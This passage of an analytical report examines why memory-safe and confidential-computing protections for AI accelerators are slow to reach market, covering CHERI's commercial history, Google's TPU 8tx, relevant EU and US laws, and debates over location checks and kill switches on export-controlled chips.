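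A shortage of skilled people also slows adoption. Tehranipoor cited an estimate of about 80,000 hardware developers, compared with almost two million software developers, and said very few of the hardware developers understand security. A vendor may have enough chip area for a security feature but nobody to verify it.

### The case for a market failure

A protection can be worth more than it costs even when demand for it is low, because the buyer of a chip may bear only a small part of the loss when an attack succeeds. Suppose a feature would cost the vendor $600 per chip in lost sales and prevent $2,000 of expected losses over the chip's life. If the buyer would bear $200 of those losses and the people whose prompts leak would bear $1,800, the buyer will pay at most $200 for the feature. The vendor therefore leaves it out, although including it would produce a net benefit of $1,400 per chip.

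Buyers also cannot easily tell a good implementation from a bad one. If the buyer in this example believes that only half of such features work, the offer falls to $100. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. When buyers cannot judge quality, they pay for average quality, and sellers of better cars leave the market. Accelerators can be harder to judge than cars because even experts often cannot inspect closed firmware. The *UK Cyber Growth Action Plan* describes a more basic problem, which is that people who make purchasing decisions often see no reason to invest in security at all.

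The third reason is that application developers and chipmakers each have reason to wait for the other. Harold writes in *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* that broad adoption of CHERI requires hardware, compilers, operating systems and applications to change together. Application developers have little reason to adapt their code before they can buy the chips. Green, Wallom and Yilmaz write in *Oxford e-Research Centre project shows the way to a secure digital future* that manufacturers need to see commercial demand before they invest the large sums that a new chip requires.

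In September 2025 Apple released iPhones that check memory tags in hardware by default for the kernel and many system processes. Apple designs the processor, the operating system and much of the compiler, so it could change them together without waiting for another company.

NVIDIA is in a similar position, which weakens the third argument as it applies to accelerators. It designs the GPU and its compiler, driver and main libraries, and its own researchers developed cuCatch and GPUArmor. It could add memory tags without anyone else's agreement. CHERI would be harder because NVIDIA's CPUs use Arm's instruction set, but the need for coordination alone cannot explain why NVIDIA's products have no tagging scheme. A better explanation is that its main customers have little demand for one, or that the losses fall on other people.

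### From Morello to the first commercial chips

CHERI is a useful test because governments have spent public money trying to correct the supposed market failure. DARPA funded the early research. In 2019 the UK launched Digital Security by Design, a programme with £70 million of public funding and more than £117 million expected from industry. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), commissioned by UKRI, the UK's research funding body, presents the programme as a response to a market failure. The programme's main hardware result was Arm's Morello prototype, which reached researchers in January 2022.

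Arm did not turn Morello into a product. Harold writes that the company "could find no commercial argument for it". This was a serious setback for CHERI, because Arm could have put it into designs that many chipmakers already license. Without Arm, CHERI had to reach the market through smaller companies and the open RISC-V instruction set.

Microsoft contributed research and engineering, and in early 2023 it released CHERIoT. David Chisnall, who had worked on CHERI at Microsoft, co-founded SCI to sell chips based on it. Microsoft and Google Research are now among SCI's partners.

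Codasip took the other commercial route, licensing processor designs to chipmakers. It announced a processor with CHERI memory protection in October 2023, according to RISC-V International's *Codasip announces first commercial implementation of CHERI memory protection* (2023). Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, then described the processor as commercially available in *An open letter regarding Cyber Resilience of the UK’s Critical National Infrastructure* (2024). But SemiWiki had reported that leading customers would get early access only in the second half of 2024. The difference matters because a chip designer would need a finished core and working compilers before committing to the processor.

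The CHERI Alliance formally launched on 12 November 2024 with organisations including Codasip, Google, the University of Cambridge and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (Black, 2024, *Announcing the launch of CHERI Alliance*). It promotes common standards and software, which should reduce the problem of everyone waiting for everyone else, but the problem remains. The Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* still lists limited production silicon, fragmented toolchains, gaps in certification, a shortage of skills and limited commercial demand among the main barriers.

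A notice on the UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), called CHERI commercially viable but found "a pattern of underinvestment" in memory safety by private companies. In May 2025, the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, announced work to move CHERI into commercial products with investment from industry (DSIT, 2025). A year later, Bradley Finn, the ministry's head of cyber innovation policy, was still asking the CHERI community for "clear evidence-based adoption stories" (Finn, 2026, *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*).

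Officials and Arm could both be right. A technology can work well enough to sell and still have too few buyers to interest a large company. The money raised since then fits that reading:

| Company | Commercial result | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SCI | Investment, September 2026 | £5 million |
| SCI | Orders | More than £2 million |
| SCI | Government contracts | £7.7 million |
| Codasip | Sale of its low-end processor business, which does not use CHERI | $14.5 million |

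SCI says that demand is overwhelming, but its government contracts are worth almost four times its orders. Its £5 million investment (about $6.7 million) is less than a quarter of what Leef estimated for designing even a simple system-on-chip. An open core lets SCI build a small chip for less than that, but it would not help much with the cost of a large accelerator.

Codasip put itself up for sale in July 2025 but found no buyer for the whole company. In April 2026 it announced it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on CHERI. The buyer, the US chip company Onsemi, took on 27 of Codasip's roughly 260 employees. Harold asks whether Codasip already had a customer to justify the change or was simply moving to a field with political support and little competition. In CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI*, Black says he sees real demand from defence and critical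 infrastructure, and says several such customers asked for finished chips instead of designs.

Even a willing buyer might hesitate to depend on a supplier this small. Codasip was a partner in DARE, a European supercomputing project with a €240 million budget. Valerio (2026) reports in *EU DARE Project Is Scrambling to Replace Codasip* that the project began to explore alternatives after Codasip changed direction. An accelerator vendor that plans chips years ahead would face the same risk if it licensed a CHERI control core from a start-up. Open designs such as CHERIoT-Ibex reduce this risk because the vendor could maintain the core itself.

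The UK programme helped to produce a CHERI prototype and much of the supporting software, so public money did address the problem of who moves first. So far, few customers pay for CHERI without government help, which suggests that coordination problems alone don't explain its slow progress. The programme's results don't show whether demand is weak because the protection is worth little or because the losses it would prevent fall on people other than the buyers.

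### What TPU 8tx shows about paying customers

Google's TPU 8tx is a better test of demand for protected accelerators because it comes from a large vendor and is built for customers who might pay. Dotson describes the target market as regulated companies and governments that want to run advanced models on sensitive data. Google presumably expects sales to them, since it announced a separate system for them. Google's Mark Lohmeyer told Gibson that customers putting AI agents into production need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure".

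The TPU 8tx is weaker evidence that customers will pay for added silicon, because it reportedly uses the same chip as the TPU 8t with a different host CPU and network. If so, Google added little or no die area for confidential customers and gave up no compute. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's claim that its modular approach delivers specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years", and the 8tx followed the 8t by less than seven months. Adding capabilities to the compute cores would have required a new chip.

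The vendors' case explains this pattern well. Google found customers with a specific need and served them by recombining parts it already had, without adding a cost to every TPU. But the 8tx also shows that some buyers want security, so vendors cannot explain every omission by saying that buyers only want speed.

The market-failure argument explains other details. Customers can't yet judge the 8tx because Google has not published its main security details. Large companies can examine more for themselves. According to TechRadar, AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. A hospital that rents a TPU has to rely on that review. Coordination was also easier than for CHERI because Google's cloud already used AMD's confidential virtual machines.

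Some of the demand for the protections may come from a change in who controls the machines. Google designed TPUs for its own data centres, where it was both vendor and operator. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google executives described selling them for use on customers' premises. Some customers will be able to host the 8tx themselves. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs and trading firms. If Google runs its Gemini models on machines that other companies operate, it may want the protections as much as its customers do.

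Nobody outside Google can yet measure what customers will pay for the protections. The 8tx has no published price, and TechRadar found that Google still stated in its documentation that TPUs could not be attached to confidential virtual machines. The most useful evidence would be sales figures and the price difference between the 8tx and the 8t for the same amount of compute. If regulated customers pay a premium of even 2%, it would roughly equal the value of the compute that CHERI would displace on a GPU.

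### Laws, standards and procurement

Several laws and standards already affect accelerator security, but none of them requires memory-safe hardware.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force since December 2024. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 | Secure design and security updates for digital products |
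| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for national laws | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Have applied since August 2025 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large AI developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights |
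| FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules | In use; certificates under the previous version became historical in September 2026 | Independent testing of cryptography that federal agencies buy |
| US Chip Security Act | A bill introduced in May 2025, which lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first | Location checks on export-controlled AI chips |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach. Only its reporting duties started in September 2026, although Today's Startup News reports that the Act came into force then. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, it will also have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. These duties make each flaw more expensive for the vendor, which increases the value of any feature that prevents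 whole classes of flaws.

The Act does not prescribe a technology, so vendors can comply without CHERI or memory tags. Its most direct effect is to strengthen the case for secure boot, because signed updates are a cheap way to deliver the fixes it requires. The Act covers products sold in the EU, so it should apply to a TPU that a customer buys for its own building, but probably not to one that Google rents out from its own data centre.

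Liability could make vendors bear more of the losses that now fall on others. The new EU directive allows individuals to claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not let a company claim for stolen model weights, which may be the most expensive loss an accelerator could cause. The company has to rely on its contract with the cloud provider instead. Proving that a missing hardware feature caused the theft would also be difficult, because attackers usually have several ways in.

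Rules about model weights apply to the companies that buy the most accelerators. The EU and California requirements let developers choose their own methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is more detailed but voluntary. It defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and recommends confidential computing for weights in use. If governments or insurers required one of the higher levels, AI labs would have to ask NVIDIA and Google for attestation and encrypted links. They would have much less reason to ask for bounds checks inside the compute cores, because such a standard would mainly be meant to prevent theft of the weights.

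Procurement rules have already changed what chipmakers build. Best said in *Security Tradeoffs* that every Rambus customer now demands certification, and that aerospace and defence buyers will not talk to a supplier without FIPS 140-3. Customers who once asked vaguely for protection against side channels now ask for specific test reports. Buyers cannot inspect security themselves, so it helps that a laboratory does it for them. But certification is expensive, and Best said that only very large companies can support many certificates at once, so more rules could drive out the small companies that sell CHERI.

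A certificate also has to test the relevant protection. FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, so it suits a root of trust or a link-encryption engine but does not test for overflows in GPU kernels. Governments that want memory-safe accelerators would need a test that buyers can name in a contract, such as detecting every overflow in a published set of GPU programs. Governments also buy far fewer accelerators than the large cloud companies, so the same requirement in a contract from one of those companies would probably influence NVIDIA more than a government programme could.

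### When security features become remote controls

The US Chip Security Act, a bill responding to the smuggling of export-controlled chips, would require a way to verify where those chips are. Such proposals, known as hardware-enabled governance, rely on the same unique keys and attestation that protect customers.

One method measures time. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it at once. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than:

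distance = 100 km × *t*

A reply after 5 ms shows that the chip is within 500 km of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can make it seem closer only if someone has copied its key and put an emulator near the server. A location check therefore depends on the root of trust at least as much as attestation does.

Critics object that a government could also control a chip that reports to it. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted optional tools that owners control, comparing them to software that finds or wipes a lost phone.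 In December 2025 NVIDIA described such a tool, which data-centre operators can choose to install to monitor their GPUs, including their location.

Reber's argument is strong against a secret or compulsory off-switch. Anyone who stole the controlling key could disable a large share of the world's AI computing at once, and nobody can recall a key built into silicon. The argument is weaker against the bill's main requirement, because a chip that reports its location does not have to accept commands. It partly applies to Petrie's off-switches, which need no secret channel but could shut down honest owners too if the licensing office failed.

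NVIDIA already has more control over the chips it has sold than the phrase "no kill switches" suggests. The signing keys that keep attackers out also let NVIDIA decide which firmware its GPUs accept, and the company can revoke a GPU's attestation certificate. These powers have narrower effects than a kill switch. An owner can usually decline a firmware update, and a GPU with a revoked certificate continues to run, though customers who check attestation will refuse to send it their weights.

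Fear of remote control could slow adoption. Chinese customers may avoid any chip whose security engine they cannot inspect, and a vendor might respond by advertising fewer security features or making them optional. Caliptra partly addresses this fear because both the vendor and the machine's owner have to authorise firmware. A buyer can ask for the same dual authorisation in a contract, along with a list of every key that can change the chip's behaviour and a description of what the chip does when it cannot reach the vendor's servers.
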